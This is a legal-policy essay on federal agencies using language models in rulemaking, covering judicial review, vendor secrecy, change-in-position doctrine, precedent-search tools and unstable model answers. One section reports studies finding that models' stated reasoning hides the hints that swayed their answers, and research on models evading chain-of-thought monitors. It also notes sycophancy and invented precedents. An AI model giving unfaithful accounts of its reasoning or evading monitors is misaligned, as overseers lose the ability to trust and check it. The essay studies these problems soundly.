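In the first example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) uses a model to find companies at high risk of breaking its rules. The model flags an unusual number of companies that lend out securities for short periods. Past enforcement data and the SEC's own knowledge of these transactions confirm the pattern, so the SEC requires such companies to disclose more. This rule raises no new legal problem because the SEC can justify it without mentioning the model.

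The second rule comes from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency trains a model on reports of side effects and then runs it on hypothetical drugs. The model predicts that drugs are extremely dangerous for children if they are taken by mouth and have a certain chemical structure and certain ingredients. The FDA doesn't know why, and its historical data do not support the finding, but the model has done well in earlier tests. The rule requires more testing of any drug with all three features.

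In the third, the Social Security Administration (SSA) trains a model on past disability claims to reduce its backlog. In tests, the model matches human accuracy on the claims it rates highly likely or highly unlikely to succeed. The SSA uses the model to approve the most promising claims automatically and move the least promising to the back of the queue.

The FDA and the SSA cannot say why their models treat a particular drug or claim as they do. They can describe how they designed, trained and tested the models. The note calls this "second-order" data and concludes that providing it would probably satisfy the letter of arbitrary-and-capricious review, since an agency that built and tested a model carefully did not act arbitrarily in using it. But the note also argues that such compliance can miss the purpose of review, because a carefully designed model can still produce arbitrary results.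 Amazon spent years on a program to rate job applicants and tried to remove its bias against women, but abandoned it because engineers could not guarantee that it would not discriminate in other ways.

Judges would also find second-order data hard to assess. In a 2011 case about beluga whales in Alaska, the court could discuss the government's population model in terms of growth rates and deaths from killer whale attacks. With the FDA's model, lawyers might argue about which optimisation algorithm the engineers should have used. Those data also wouldn't show which factors affected a result. If Congress tells the FDA to consider three factors, the agency can supply data on all three, but the model might give two of them 99.99% of the weight or infer a fourth that Congress ruled out.

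Human officials can be arbitrary too, but the note argues that they usually know they may have to explain themselves and that common sense limits their mistakes. An SSA employee would notice if every claim sent to the back of the queue came from someone named Daniel, while the model would not recognize the problem. But the SSA could find the pattern without relying on the model, by having an employee review the delayed claims or by running a simple program that checks them for odd similarities.

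The note may also overstate what the letter of the law allows. The FDA wants to apply its model to a combination of features for which it has no supporting historical data. The model's good results on other drugs are weak evidence that it would be accurate for this combination. The Lake Erie ruling suggests that a court could call the rule arbitrary for that reason alone, without examining how the FDA designed the model.

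### Deference, and checks after the rule takes effect

Courts usually defer more to agencies on technical questions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court said judges must generally be most deferential when an agency makes predictions within its expertise at the frontiers of science. *Machine Rulemaking* doubts that this deference should automatically extend to machine learning. The FDA's expertise is in drugs, not in training models. And if the SSA uses a model to find the date of a claimant's last doctor's appointment, anyone can look up the right answer. The difficulty of a question may justify deference, but the use of a complicated tool does not, so a court should not defer to an agency's summary of an engineer's letter just because a language model wrote it.

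The note's main proposal is to continue the scrutiny after a rule takes effect. Agencies would publish annual reports on a model's error rates and strange results, and people could challenge the decision to keep using the model. Congress could require this. Until it does, people can petition an agency to repeal a rule and sue if it refuses, but courts review such refusals very deferentially.

The note argues for continued scrutiny partly because models may keep learning as agencies use them. That argument needs adjusting for language models, since the internal numbers of most commercial ones do not change during ordinary use. Their behaviour can still change when the vendor releases a new version or the agency gives them different material. An annual report may therefore come too late, and the agency should repeat its tests whenever the vendor changes the model.

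### The older debate about opaque algorithms

*Machine Rulemaking* takes a middle position in a debate that began before language models could draft a preamble. Coglianese and David Lehr took the most optimistic position in 2017 and 2019, arguing that agencies can explain a model's purpose, data, design and test results, and that the APA has never required courts to "peer into the minds of government administrators".

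In 2019, Katherine Strandburg also thought that a description of the model's parts, training data and test results might be enough, but she put more weight on how having to explain a decision affects the person making it. The law requires human officials to give reasons because their minds cannot be inspected and are prone to bias. Officials who expect to give reasons have an incentive to make decisions they can defend, and a model has no such incentive.

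David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho (2020) doubted that ordinary judicial review would control these systems, because courts are unlikely to examine them systematically. They wanted a new way to hold agencies accountable, and discussed using arbitrary-and-capricious review to make agencies benchmark their models. Benchmarking would suit the SSA, which can compare thousands of the model's predictions with its staff's decisions. It is less useful for a one-off choice, such as an inspection interval, because there may be nothing comparable to measure.

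### A sliding scale of scrutiny

In *Determining the Reasonableness of Regulating with AI*, Orbea and Froude, who work for Democracy Forward, propose that a court's scrutiny depend on how the agency used AI. Courts would consider how much discretion Congress gave the agency, where in the process it used AI, and whether the subject affects people's rights or safety. No single factor would be decisive.

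A court would look least closely at staff who use a model to find facts in the record for a narrow rule that Congress ordered, such as one requiring companies to disclose their use of minerals from a war zone. It would look most closely at an agency that gives a model the comments and past rules and asks it to draft a new policy on where to house pregnant teenagers who arrived in the country alone. In the second case, the paper proposes that courts examine the model itself and, where necessary, reject its use altogether.

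Orbea and Froude's discretion factor partly reverses existing practice, since courts usually defer more to an agency with a broad mandate. They respond that broad discretion involves more value judgments, and that an agency should take more care over who makes them. That fits the court's insistence in *Sierra Club* that the policy decision stay with the agency. But the three factors leave out what officials did with the model's output. Under them, a court would closely scrutinise a model-written draft of the FAA's inspection rule because the rule affects safety, even if engineers had repeated every calculation. The engineers' work should count in the agency's favour, and a court can assess it more easily than it can assess the model.

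### Crews's warning about *Portland Cement*

The APA's text is a problem for any argument that an agency must disclose its prompts or training data. The statute requires notice of a proposed rule and a chance to comment, but does not expressly require an agency to publish the data behind the proposal. In *Vermont Yankee* (1978), the Supreme Court told judges not to add procedures to those in the APA. Brett Kavanaugh, then an appeals court judge, wrote in 2008 that *Portland Cement* "cannot be squared with the text" of the statute. Hickman (2024) lists that doctrine among those at risk from textualism, which holds judges closely to a statute's words.

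Crews thinks *Portland Cement* could plausibly cover a model's forecast or its suggestions for new regulation, because these resemble a staff report. It probably would not cover software that sorts comments, since the comments are already public. Requiring agencies to disclose prompts would extend the doctrine, and Crews warns that each extension gives the Supreme Court another chance to abolish it. If it did, challengers could also lose access to ordinary test data.

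He would prefer courts to enforce customs that agencies develop themselves. For example, the APA does not set a minimum comment period, but 30 days became the norm after a federal advisory body recommended it, and courts now treat it as the usual minimum. The same body is studying AI, and agencies might eventually settle on a standard form of disclosure. But a custom needs a visible practice, and Dooling has observed that agencies do not acknowledge using AI in particular rules. If that continues, courts will have no custom of disclosure to enforce.

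Agencies would still have some duties to explain their models if courts abandoned *Portland Cement*. The Clean Air Act requires the EPA to publish the data and methodology behind many of its proposals, including air quality standards. For other agencies, the duty to explain a forecast also comes from arbitrary-and-capricious review. Hickman lists the demanding version of that review as vulnerable too, but a court applying even a milder version could hardly accept a number whose only support is that a computer produced it.

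### What vendors keep secret

An agency cannot disclose what its vendor will not tell it. For example, DOGE built SweetREX mainly on Google's Gemini, and HUD was unlikely to know fully how Google had trained Gemini. In *FAR from the APA*, published in Notice & Comment, James Goodwin and Arvind Salem, of the Center for Progressive Reform, blame federal purchasing rules. Agencies mostly buy AI under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which directs them to buy commercial products where they can, on much the same terms as other customers. Agencies can ask for the training data, the model's internal numbers or the audit logs, but Part 12 gives them little power to insist.

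Under both Biden and Trump, the White House budget office issued memos on buying AI that direct agencies but do not bind vendors. In March 2026, the General Services Administration proposed a contract clause that would bind vendors directly, and the technology industry objected that it threatened intellectual property. Goodwin and Salem want agencies to use Part 15 instead, a slower process that lets them negotiate terms on training and auditing.

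Salem's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence*, in The Regulatory Review, explains why training data might matter in court. Developers train commercial models partly on internet forums, which contain racist remarks and other material that no official may lawfully base a decision on. If that material influences a recommendation that the agency adopts, the agency has in some sense relied on an improper factor.

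The concern is legitimate, but disclosing a model's training sources would not resolve it. The list would show that the model had processed racist posts, scientific papers and court opinions, but not whether any of them affected the FAA's inspection interval. Goodwin and Salem therefore go too far in concluding that agencies generally cannot buy a model under Part 12 and also follow the APA. An agency that uses the model to polish its engineers' reasons can comply with the APA without knowing the training data.

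An agency can also test a model whose design is secret. Salem describes a program for assessing disabled patients that Arkansas hired a company to build in 2016. The program reduced an amputee's care because the patient had no "foot problems". Anyone comparing the patient with the result could see the mistake. For ordinary tests, the most useful contract terms are probably the right to run them and publish the results, guaranteed access to the same version for as long as a lawsuit might last, and notice of any changes.

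### Can a model explain itself?

Anyone can ask a language model for its reasons, which was not possible with most older predictive models. According to Ping's *Iterative Reasoning, Arbitrary Results*, an agency would need the model's decision to fit the evidence and its explanation to be detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the result. The explanation should also match the process that actually produced the answer, a property researchers call faithfulness. Ping connects faithfulness to the *Chenery* rule, because an explanation that a model makes up after reaching its answer resembles a post hoc rationalization.

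Ping examines chain-of-thought prompting, in which the user has the model write out intermediate steps, sometimes just by adding "think step-by-step". Early studies found that this improved accuracy on arithmetic and logic problems and reduced hallucinations. Later studies found that models could depart from their earlier steps at the last one, and that the written steps could make the remaining hallucinations harder to detect. Ping concludes that the method is "still in its infancy" and worries that plausible explanations will make officials too trusting. Many newer models write out their steps without special instructions, so the main question now is whether those steps reflect how the model reached its answer.

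Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' explanations reveal what influenced their answers in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions from 13 reasoning tasks and added a bias to the prompts, such as making option A the right answer to every worked example or having the user suggest an answer. The bias lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points, and the models wrote explanations supporting the wrong answers. They read 426 explanations that supported biased answers, and only one mentioned the bias.

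These models are now very old, but Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar problem in models trained to reason at length (*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, 2025). They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a user's suggestion or an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Claude's explanations that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so an agency cannot treat length as a sign that an explanation is faithful.

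An official could produce the same effect by accident. Suppose someone at the FAA writes, "I think 1,000 flights is about right, but what do the tests show?" The model might recommend 1,000 because the official suggested it, but justify the number entirely from airlines' maintenance records. If the official believes the explanation and adopts it, they will have mistaken their own guess for independent analysis, but the FAA's reason will not be contrived, because nobody there is hiding anything.

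A model can follow a hint without writing down any steps, so its written working may not show that it did. But Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025) that models found it much harder to hide what they were doing when a task was hard enough to require written steps. This suggests that a model's working is better evidence of how it calculated a crack growth rate than of why it preferred one policy. None of these experiments measures how faithfully the models agencies use in late 2026 describe their reasoning when drafting rules.

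### Causes and justifications

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of asking it to explain itself, an approach called interpretability. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One part of the calculation estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, it gave an unfaithful explanation, describing the method taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the one.

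An account like this for a whole preamble is a long way off. Lindsey and colleagues reported that their method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a preamble is far longer and more complicated than a sum. An agency could not rely on such a method to prove to a court why a model made a particular recommendation.

Even a complete account of the model's calculations would not replace the explanation that the APA requires. A causal explanation of the recommendation to inspect every 500 flights would show how the model's calculations led from the words of the prompt to the number 500. A legal justification would cite the crack tests, the alloys airlines use and the cost of grounding aircraft, and explain why they make 500 a reasonable choice. Similarly, a scan of an FAA engineer's brain would show what caused the engineer's choice, but no court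 would accept it in place of the tests.

Ping's faithfulness requirement is therefore too broad if it applies to every use of a model. *Chenery* holds an agency to its own grounds. If FAA engineers check a model's argument against the tests and adopt it because they find it convincing, the argument is the agency's ground, even if something else caused the model to write it. Faithfulness matters much more if the agency adopts the recommendation without checking the argument, because the model's explanation is then the only account of how the result was reached.

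The causes of a model's recommendation also matter when a statute forbids an agency to consider a factor. Suppose a model recommends an ozone limit of 65 parts per billion and justifies it only with health studies. The EPA may not consider compliance costs, but it cannot tell from the explanation whether they influenced the number. To check, it can run the request many times with high cost figures in the background material and many times with low ones. If the recommended limit tends to rise with the costs, the model's explanation omits something that affected the result, and the EPA should not rely on it. If the limit stays the same, arguments about cost in the training data may still have influenced it, so the EPA would need to justify 65 from the health evidence itself.

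## Departing from earlier positions

Agencies may change their minds, and often do when a new president takes office or new evidence appears. Under the change-in-position doctrine, an agency must show that it knows it is departing from an existing policy and give good reasons for the new one. It must also consider reliance interests, the stake people have in the old policy because they arranged their affairs around it. Somebody at the agency has to know what it said before to meet these requirements. An agency can use a language model to write a preamble without anyone checking its earlier positions, but the model can also help staff find those positions by searching old documents much faster than they can.

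### How the Supreme Court built the doctrine

The duty to show awareness of a change comes from *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2009). The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) enforces a ban on indecent broadcasts, and its earlier rulings had excused a single swear word used only for emphasis. In 2004, after the singer Bono swore during the Golden Globe Awards, the FCC said that one such word could be indecent and that any contrary interpretation was "no longer good law". It later found two awards shows on Fox indecent. An appeals court wanted the FCC to explain why its original reasons no longer held and why the new policy served the statute at least as well.

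The Supreme Court thought this demanded too much. The new policy has to be lawful and supported by good reasons, and the agency has to prefer it to the old one, but the agency doesn't have to prove that it is better. The Court took a "conscious change of course" as adequate evidence of that preference. But an agency may not depart from a policy silently or ignore rules that are still in effect. It must explain the change in more detail if its new factual findings contradict the old ones, or if people have seriously relied on the old policy. The FCC won because it had openly disavowed its earlier approach and had good reasons for the new one.

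In *Encino Motorcars v. Navarro* (2016), the Supreme Court refused to defer to a Department of Labor rule even though the department had acknowledged changing its position. Since 1978, the department had treated service advisors, who sell repairs at car dealerships, as exempt from overtime pay. It reversed this position in the 2011 rule. The department noted its old position and the dealers' reliance on it, and said it had "carefully considered" the comments, but it gave little reason for its new reading beyond its belief that the reading was reasonable. The Court found this inadequate because dealers had built their pay plans around the exemption for decades. The rule therefore lost the deference that courts then gave to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes, a practice the Court ended in 2024.

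According to an essay in Notice & Comment, the Supreme Court first applied the reliance requirement in ordinary arbitrary-and-capricious review in *Regents*, the 2020 case about a program protecting people who had come to the country as children. The government argued that recipients had no legal interest in the program because it protected them for only two years at a time and expressly conferred no substantive rights. The Court knew of no authority for the view that such disclaimers automatically rule out reliance. They affect how much weight the reliance deserves, but the Department of Homeland Security had to do the weighing itself. Recipients had started degrees and careers and bought homes, and the department could have considered letting them finish a course of study or a medical treatment. The Court did not require it to do either.

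The current test comes from *Food and Drug Administration v. Wages and White Lion Investments* (2025), in which makers of flavoured e-cigarette liquids challenged the FDA's refusal to let them sell their products. A court first asks whether the agency changed an existing policy, for example by acting inconsistently with an earlier position or reversing its views. If it did, the court asks whether the agency showed that it knew it was making a change, gave good reasons for it, and considered serious reliance interests.

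The FDA won most of the case on the first question because its guidance had been noncommittal. The agency had never explicitly told the manufacturers to compare their dessert, candy and fruit flavours with tobacco-flavoured products, but the Court regarded that requirement as a "predictable outgrowth" of the guidance and therefore not a change.

The Court assumed "without deciding" that the doctrine covers positions an agency has stated only in non-binding guidance, because both sides had assumed so. It noted that it had traditionally applied the doctrine to positions expressed more formally. *Regents* did concern a policy statement, but that statement set up a standard process for reviewing individual cases. A later court could therefore let an agency abandon a position in an ordinary guidance letter without acknowledging the change. That would matter a great deal for model-written rules,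 since many of the statements a model might contradict are in such letters.

### A contradiction nobody noticed

Suppose the FAA's lawyers stated in a published 2016 interpretation that "touch-and-go" training landings do not count toward inspection intervals. Ten years later, a model drafts the preamble to a new inspection rule and writes that every landing counts. Nobody looks for earlier interpretations, and the head of the agency signs the rule.

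If the 2016 interpretation is a position the doctrine covers, the FAA has acted inconsistently with it and cannot show that it knew it was changing position, because nobody knew. The preamble may give excellent reasons for counting every landing, and those would be enough if the FAA had never addressed the question. But in *Fox*, the Supreme Court was willing to infer that the agency preferred its new policy because the change was conscious, and an accidental change doesn't support that inference. Under *Chenery*, the FAA's lawyers cannot fix the omission by explaining in court why the new approach is better.

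The model may never have processed the interpretation. Ascher notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that models can do poorly on specific factual questions unless someone gives them the relevant documents. Even if the FAA had included the interpretation in the model's files, doing so would not have made any official aware of it unless the model flagged the conflict and someone read the warning.

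Having the model add a sentence saying that the rule supersedes all inconsistent earlier statements probably wouldn't be enough, because a sentence that would fit any rule doesn't show that the agency was aware of its earlier statement about training landings. The FCC also disavowed its earlier rulings in general terms, but it identified the question on which it was changing its view and explained why.

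The FAA has better defences, as it could argue that the interpretation was only guidance or that the contradiction made no difference to the outcome. But this kind of breach is much easier to prove than a contrived reason. A challenger needs only the two documents, and an airline that has followed the 2016 interpretation for ten years probably already has a copy of it.

### When a vendor's update changes the results

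A policy can also shift without anyone writing anything new. Suppose the FAA lets an airline inspect less often if its maintenance program provides "an equivalent level of safety". A language model reads each application and recommends an answer, which staff almost always adopt. The vendor then replaces the model with a newer version. The FAA keeps the same standard and prompt, but the new version is stricter. Out of 100 applications, the FAA now approves 40, where it would have approved 70 with the old version. At least 30 applications are therefore denied that would have been approved before, although no official decided to be stricter.

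No court appears to have ruled on a case like this. To bring the update under the doctrine, an airline would first have to show that it changed an existing policy. The written standard has not changed, so the airline would have to rely on how the FAA had applied it. The airline could cite *Encino*, where an enforcement practice counted as a position, but that practice had lasted for decades. A few months of approvals would be much weaker evidence of a policy than several years of them.

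The airline would also have to show that the new version caused the drop in approvals, since later applications might have been weaker. Running the same applications through both versions would settle this, but the vendor may have withdrawn the old one. Two different answers to similar applications would not be enough, because a model's answers can vary by chance.

Judge McMahon's reasoning about ChatGPT in the humanities grants case would make the FAA responsible for results that it adopted, though the agency might attribute any change to the vendor. The FAA issued the refusals, and the vendor has no power to refuse an application and may not know that the FAA's standard exists.

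A better reply for the FAA is that its policy is the written standard and that the new version of the model misapplied it, as a strict new examiner might. But a new examiner handles only a few files, while an update affects every application from the day it takes effect, so it is more like an order telling all examiners to be stricter. If the FAA regards the new results as mistakes, it should correct them, because it can't disown the stricter reading and keep enforcing it.

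The hardest premise to defend is that an agency can change its position without meaning to. Some of the Supreme Court's examples of change in *Wages* sound deliberate, such as reversing "former views", but an agency can also act inconsistently with an earlier position, which does not have to be deliberate. This broader description makes more sense of the doctrine, because otherwise an agency could escape the duty to show awareness of a change by being unaware of it. On that reading, the FAA has changed its position if the shift is systematic and staff keep adopting the results. It would then fail the rest of the test because it neither acknowledged the change nor gave reasons for it.

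This would be difficult to prove. In *Wages*, the manufacturers argued that the FDA had secretly applied an internal July 2021 memo that described the lack of a randomised trial, or of a study following the same people over time, as a "fatal flaw" in an application. They pointed out that the FDA had rejected every application for flavoured products until well after it denied theirs. The FDA replied that the memo had played no role. The Court accepted this because the manufacturers had not made the strong showing of bad faith required before a court will question an agency's account.

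The FAA could sincerely but mistakenly say that it had applied the same standard throughout. The airline could not show bad faith, because there was none. Its best argument would be that the bad-faith rule protects officials from questions about their motives, and that comparing two versions of a program does not require such questions.

A model's answers can also stay the same when the agency changes its position. E&E News' *EPA's new AI tool disagrees with Zeldin on climate change* describes a language model that the EPA had customised for its staff. The agency's head, Lee Zeldin, was expected to try to undo its finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, but the tool kept producing answers that supported the finding. One employee also appeared to get an answer that wrongly named power plants, rather than transportation, as the largest source of US climate pollution. The EPA was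 expected to argue that power plants contribute too little to justify regulating them. A model trained on documents written before a reversal may give the agency's old position, so staff who paste in its answers may contradict the new one.

### Reasons that leave out the people who relied

Suppose instead that the FAA has required an inspection every 1,000 flights since 2016 and now wants one every 500. An official tells a model to defend the change. The model writes 40 pages that acknowledge the old rule and give good reasons for the new one based on the crack tests, far more than the Labor Department offered in *Encino*. But the pages don't mention the regional airlines that closed hangars and signed ten-year maintenance contracts because they expected inspections every 1,000 flights.

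*Regents* is the closest precedent. The Department of Homeland Security gave a reason for ending the program, but the Court still found the decision arbitrary, partly because the department had not considered reliance. The FAA's evidence about cracks might well justify overriding the airlines' interests, but the FAA has to make that judgment, and it can't if it doesn't know about the contracts.

The official's instruction helps to explain the omission, because models tend to be sycophantic. *Some First Principles* adds that over a long conversation, models can come to treat the user's premises as settled, a problem sometimes called contextual drift. If an official has spent an hour refining the case for 500 flights, the model is unlikely to mention unprompted who would lose by it.

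Asking a model who relied on the old rule may not help much, because it will probably list airlines, repair shops and manufacturers, a plausible answer for almost any maintenance rule. The closed hangars are facts about particular companies, and an agency can learn such facts from comments. The Labor Department learned of the dealers' reliance from a comment by their trade association. It is more useful to have a model search the comments for everyone who describes an investment made under the old rule. An agency that ends a policy by memo, as Homeland Security did, has no comments to search.

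The FAA should find out who relied on the old interval before it settles on the new one, so that it can still consider alternatives, such as giving airlines with existing contracts more time.

Reliance is also a weak point in plans to repeal regulations in bulk. A repeal is always a change of position, and because it names the rule it removes, the agency can easily show that it knows it is changing position. Finding out who relied on the rule is harder. According to *Some First Principles*, the Treasury Department has reported a tool that, like DOGE's, can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents. A program that compares a regulation with its statute may find that the law no longer requires the regulation, but neither text will show who has built a business around it.

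### Tools that search for earlier positions

Language models can also help an agency avoid accidental contradictions. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation sees enormous potential in using AI to search the Code of Federal Regulations for duplication and for rules that deviate from their statutes. Governments often don't know what their own law contains. In 2024, San Francisco's voters told the city to simplify its system of boards and commissions. Stanford HAI's *Cleaning Up Policy Sludge* reports that a civil grand jury found the city had no central list of commissions. The municipal code and related resolutions total 16 million words.

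*What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) describes STARA, a program that finds every provision relevant to a legal question. It divides a legal code into provisions and attaches the definitions and cross-references each one depends on. It can then narrow the search by keyword before a language model judges whether each remaining provision is relevant.

In *Benchmarking Legal RAG*, Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) compared STARA, which some of them had helped to develop, with survey tools sold by Westlaw and LexisNexis. They used 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance law and took the answers from a survey that Labor Department lawyers spend more than six months compiling each year. Recall is the share of the true "yes" answers that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its "yes" answers that are correct.

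| Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| STARA, scored against the department's survey | 87% | 76% |
| STARA, after corrections to the survey | 89% | 94% |
| Westlaw AI | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 29% | 69% |

Westlaw's high recall is less impressive than it looks, because a program that answered "yes" to every question would have 100% recall and the same 50% precision. The survey contradicted 181 of STARA's "yes" answers, but 135 of those turned out to be real provisions that the department's lawyers had missed, which shows that a careful search by experts can miss a lot. STARA's corrected figures reflect this finding, but Afane and colleagues made a full correction only for STARA, so those figures aren't directly comparable with those of the commercial tools.

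Finding an agency's own earlier positions is harder than this, partly because many of them are not in statutes. In the benchmark, STARA searched only statutes, so it missed rules on part-time work that Utah, Oregon and Nevada had set through regulations or policy documents. It would have missed the FAA's 2016 interpretation for the same reason. STARA can now also search the Code of Federal Regulations, according to RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, but that code does not contain preambles or letters. Commercial tools have had similar gaps. A law teacher writing in Notice & Comment reported that Lexis+ AI at first included decisions from only a few agencies, and that a later expansion to "all regulatory decisions" still left out other agency material.

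A search can also return positions the agency no longer holds. Many of STARA's remaining errors involved expired rules that were still printed in the code, such as a Michigan benefit formula for claims before October 2000. The change-in-position doctrine concerns existing policy, so staff have to check whether the agency has withdrawn the positions the tool finds. In *Wages*, the FDA rescinded one of its internal memos after eight days.

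The answers also depend on how a user runs the search. When Afane and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about three states at a time instead of all of them, 12 of 24 answers changed, and its accuracy rose from 66% to 83%. *Some First Principles* recommends asking a model the same question more than once, in slightly different words, because disagreement between the answers reveals uncertainty.

Finding documents on the same subject is also easier than recognising that two of them conflict. *Policy Central* (2026), which describes a tool for police departments' policies, notes that conflicting rules may be worded differently. The FAA's interpretation refers to "touch-and-go" training and the new preamble refers to "every landing", so a search for similar wording might not connect them. *Policy Central* also cites recent work in which language models failed to detect conflicts across clinical guidelines.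 *CLASH* (2026) describes another tool designed to find contradictions across collections of policy documents.

*A Systematic Evaluation of Traditional Privacy Policy Analysis Tools Against LLMs* (2026) tested how well several combinations of models and prompts found contradictions in companies' privacy policies. Only 18 of the 120 contradictions they flagged were real, and no combination found all 18. Privacy policies differ from agency documents, so the FAA's results might be better or worse. But reading 120 flagged passages to find 18 real conflicts would still take lawyers much less time than defending a lawsuit.

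### Missed precedents and invented ones

A search tool can miss an earlier position or invent one. If the tool misses the 2016 interpretation, the FAA departs from that interpretation without saying so and without considering the airlines that relied on it. To fix this, the FAA has to acknowledge the change, explain it and weigh the airlines' reliance, and it may then choose a different rule.

An invented precedent makes the agency's explanation false. The 2024 version of *Hallucination-Free?* reports an example from legal research in which a Westlaw tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules to support a claim about deadlines that was probably also wrong. Suppose a model invents a 2014 interpretation under which every landing counts, and the FAA writes in its preamble that it is following a long-standing position. As with an invented study, the harm depends on how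 much the FAA relied on it. If the crack tests support the choice anyway, the FAA could simply delete the false citation.

The errors do the most damage together. If the model invents the 2014 interpretation and misses the 2016 one, the FAA will tell the public that nothing has changed when it has reversed its position.

Staff can catch an invented precedent by looking it up, but they have no such check for one the tool missed. Even a tool with high recall is likely to miss at least one precedent when many are relevant. Suppose ten earlier FAA statements bear on how to count landings, and a tool has an 89% chance of finding each, independently of the others. The chance that it finds all ten is 0.89 to the power of 10, or about 31%. A second, independent search would raise that to about 89%, but two searches are likely to miss the same oddly worded document. About a third of STARA's misses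 came from two questions, largely because its keyword filter had excluded provisions with unusual phrasing.

An agency should therefore set its tools to find as many earlier statements as possible, even if that produces more false hits, because staff can read and discard those. In the proposed rule, it can also list the statements it has found and ask commenters to identify any others. Airlines that have relied on the 2016 interpretation would have good reason to mention it. The agency should ask at the proposal stage because, as the Americans for Prosperity Foundation points out, an agency is usually stuck with the reasons and record it publishes with a final rule, while a judge can withdraw and correct an opinion.

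## Treating like cases alike

The change-in-position doctrine compares an agency's present policy with its earlier one. But an agency can also be inconsistent under a single policy, by treating people differently when their cases are alike. Suppose two airlines submit identical maintenance programs and ask the FAA for permission to inspect less often. If the FAA approves one and refuses the other under the same policy, the airline it refused has good reason to complain.

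### When courts object to unequal treatment

Under arbitrary-and-capricious review, courts expect an agency to treat similar cases similarly or explain why it did not. In *Melody Music v. FCC* (1965), the FCC had refused to renew a radio station's licence because its owners had taken part in rigged television quiz shows. It had renewed NBC's licences at about the same time, although NBC was also connected with the shows. The D.C. Circuit sent the case back because the FCC had not explained the difference.

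Agencies can often explain why they treated two cases differently, since few cases are identical. The rule also has less force in benefits cases. A court upholds a Social Security disability decision if substantial evidence supports it, and the Supreme Court accepted in *Consolo v. Federal Maritime Commission* (1966) that the same evidence can support two inconsistent conclusions. Two claimants with the same back injury could therefore receive opposite decisions, and a court might uphold both. The claimants would probably never find out, because their files are confidential.

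Agencies must also follow their own regulations, a rule named after *Accardi v. Shaughnessy* (1954). Joseph Accardi, who faced deportation, had asked the Board of Immigration Appeals to let him stay. The regulations required the board to use its own judgment, but Accardi alleged that the attorney general had already circulated a list of "unsavory characters" to deport that included Accardi. The Supreme Court held that the attorney general could not dictate the board's decision while those regulations were in force. Accardi got a chance to prove his allegation, but he lost the following year because the trial judge found that the board had decided for itself.

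The *Accardi* rule, which requires agencies to follow their own regulations, supports consistency because a regulation applies the same terms to everyone it covers. It could also limit how agencies use models. If a regulation tells FAA examiners to judge each maintenance program themselves, an examiner who adopts a model's answer without reading the file has arguably violated the regulation. However, courts let agencies relax some procedural rules when doing so causes no one substantial harm.

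If a model caused the FAA to treat the two airlines differently, the agency would struggle to defend the difference, because the files are identical and it could point to no relevant distinction. A random draw by software would explain the refusal but not justify it. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) note in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* that Virginia's highest court removed a judge who had settled a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

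### Why one file can produce two answers

Setting the temperature to zero stops the random draw but not the rounding differences. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add them can change the total. A computer that kept only three digits would add 100, 0.4 and 0.4 from left to right and get 100, because it would round off each 0.4. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 101. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that vendors' servers may add numbers in different orders depending on their hardware and how busy they are, but they can't be sure because the vendors don't publish the details.

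The wording and order of a file can also change the answer, because a model calculates its probabilities from the whole text. It may be more likely to recommend approval when the file opens with the airline's safety record, and refusal when the same file opens with the airline's accidents. Repeating the request will not reveal this, because each version of the file may get the same answer every time. A vendor's update to the model can also lead to different answers for two similar applicants whose files arrive a day apart.

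### Tests on legal questions

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme measured how often models give different answers to the same legal question. They took 500 federal appeals cases in which one judge had dissented and had a model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one paragraph of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then asked three models which side should win, putting each question to each model 20 times with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 gave both answers at least once on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

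A single differing answer in 20 runs was enough to count a question as unstable, so these figures do not mean that half of Gemini's answers were random. A model that gives the minority answer 10% of the time has about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of giving it at least once in 20 runs.

A legal expert also compared pairs of contradictory answers from the same model and found no unsound analysis in any of them. The model had weighed the arguments differently each time. A court could therefore uphold either the FAA's approval letter or its refusal letter under *State Farm*, just as it could uphold either of the two equally sound preambles for different inspection intervals.

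In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked 15 models whether an insurance policy covered a loss, wording the question nine ways for each of 138 scenarios. In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario, at least one wording changed the answer. Some of the wordings would confuse people too, such as asking whether the reader disagrees that John is not covered. Many of the models were also small, and the researchers deliberately chose models with little training beyond predicting text and following instructions. GPT-4 was much more consistent, giving the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios.

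According to Purushothama and colleagues, Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five scenarios for *Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025). He found that the models' answers depended considerably on wording, across various models and training methods.

### What newer models have changed

In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 newer models and settings on 15 split decisions from the United States, Ireland, and England and Wales. They gave each model the facts and an argument for each side, then swapped the order of the two sides. The swap changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, and in 11% to 18% for the large commercial models.

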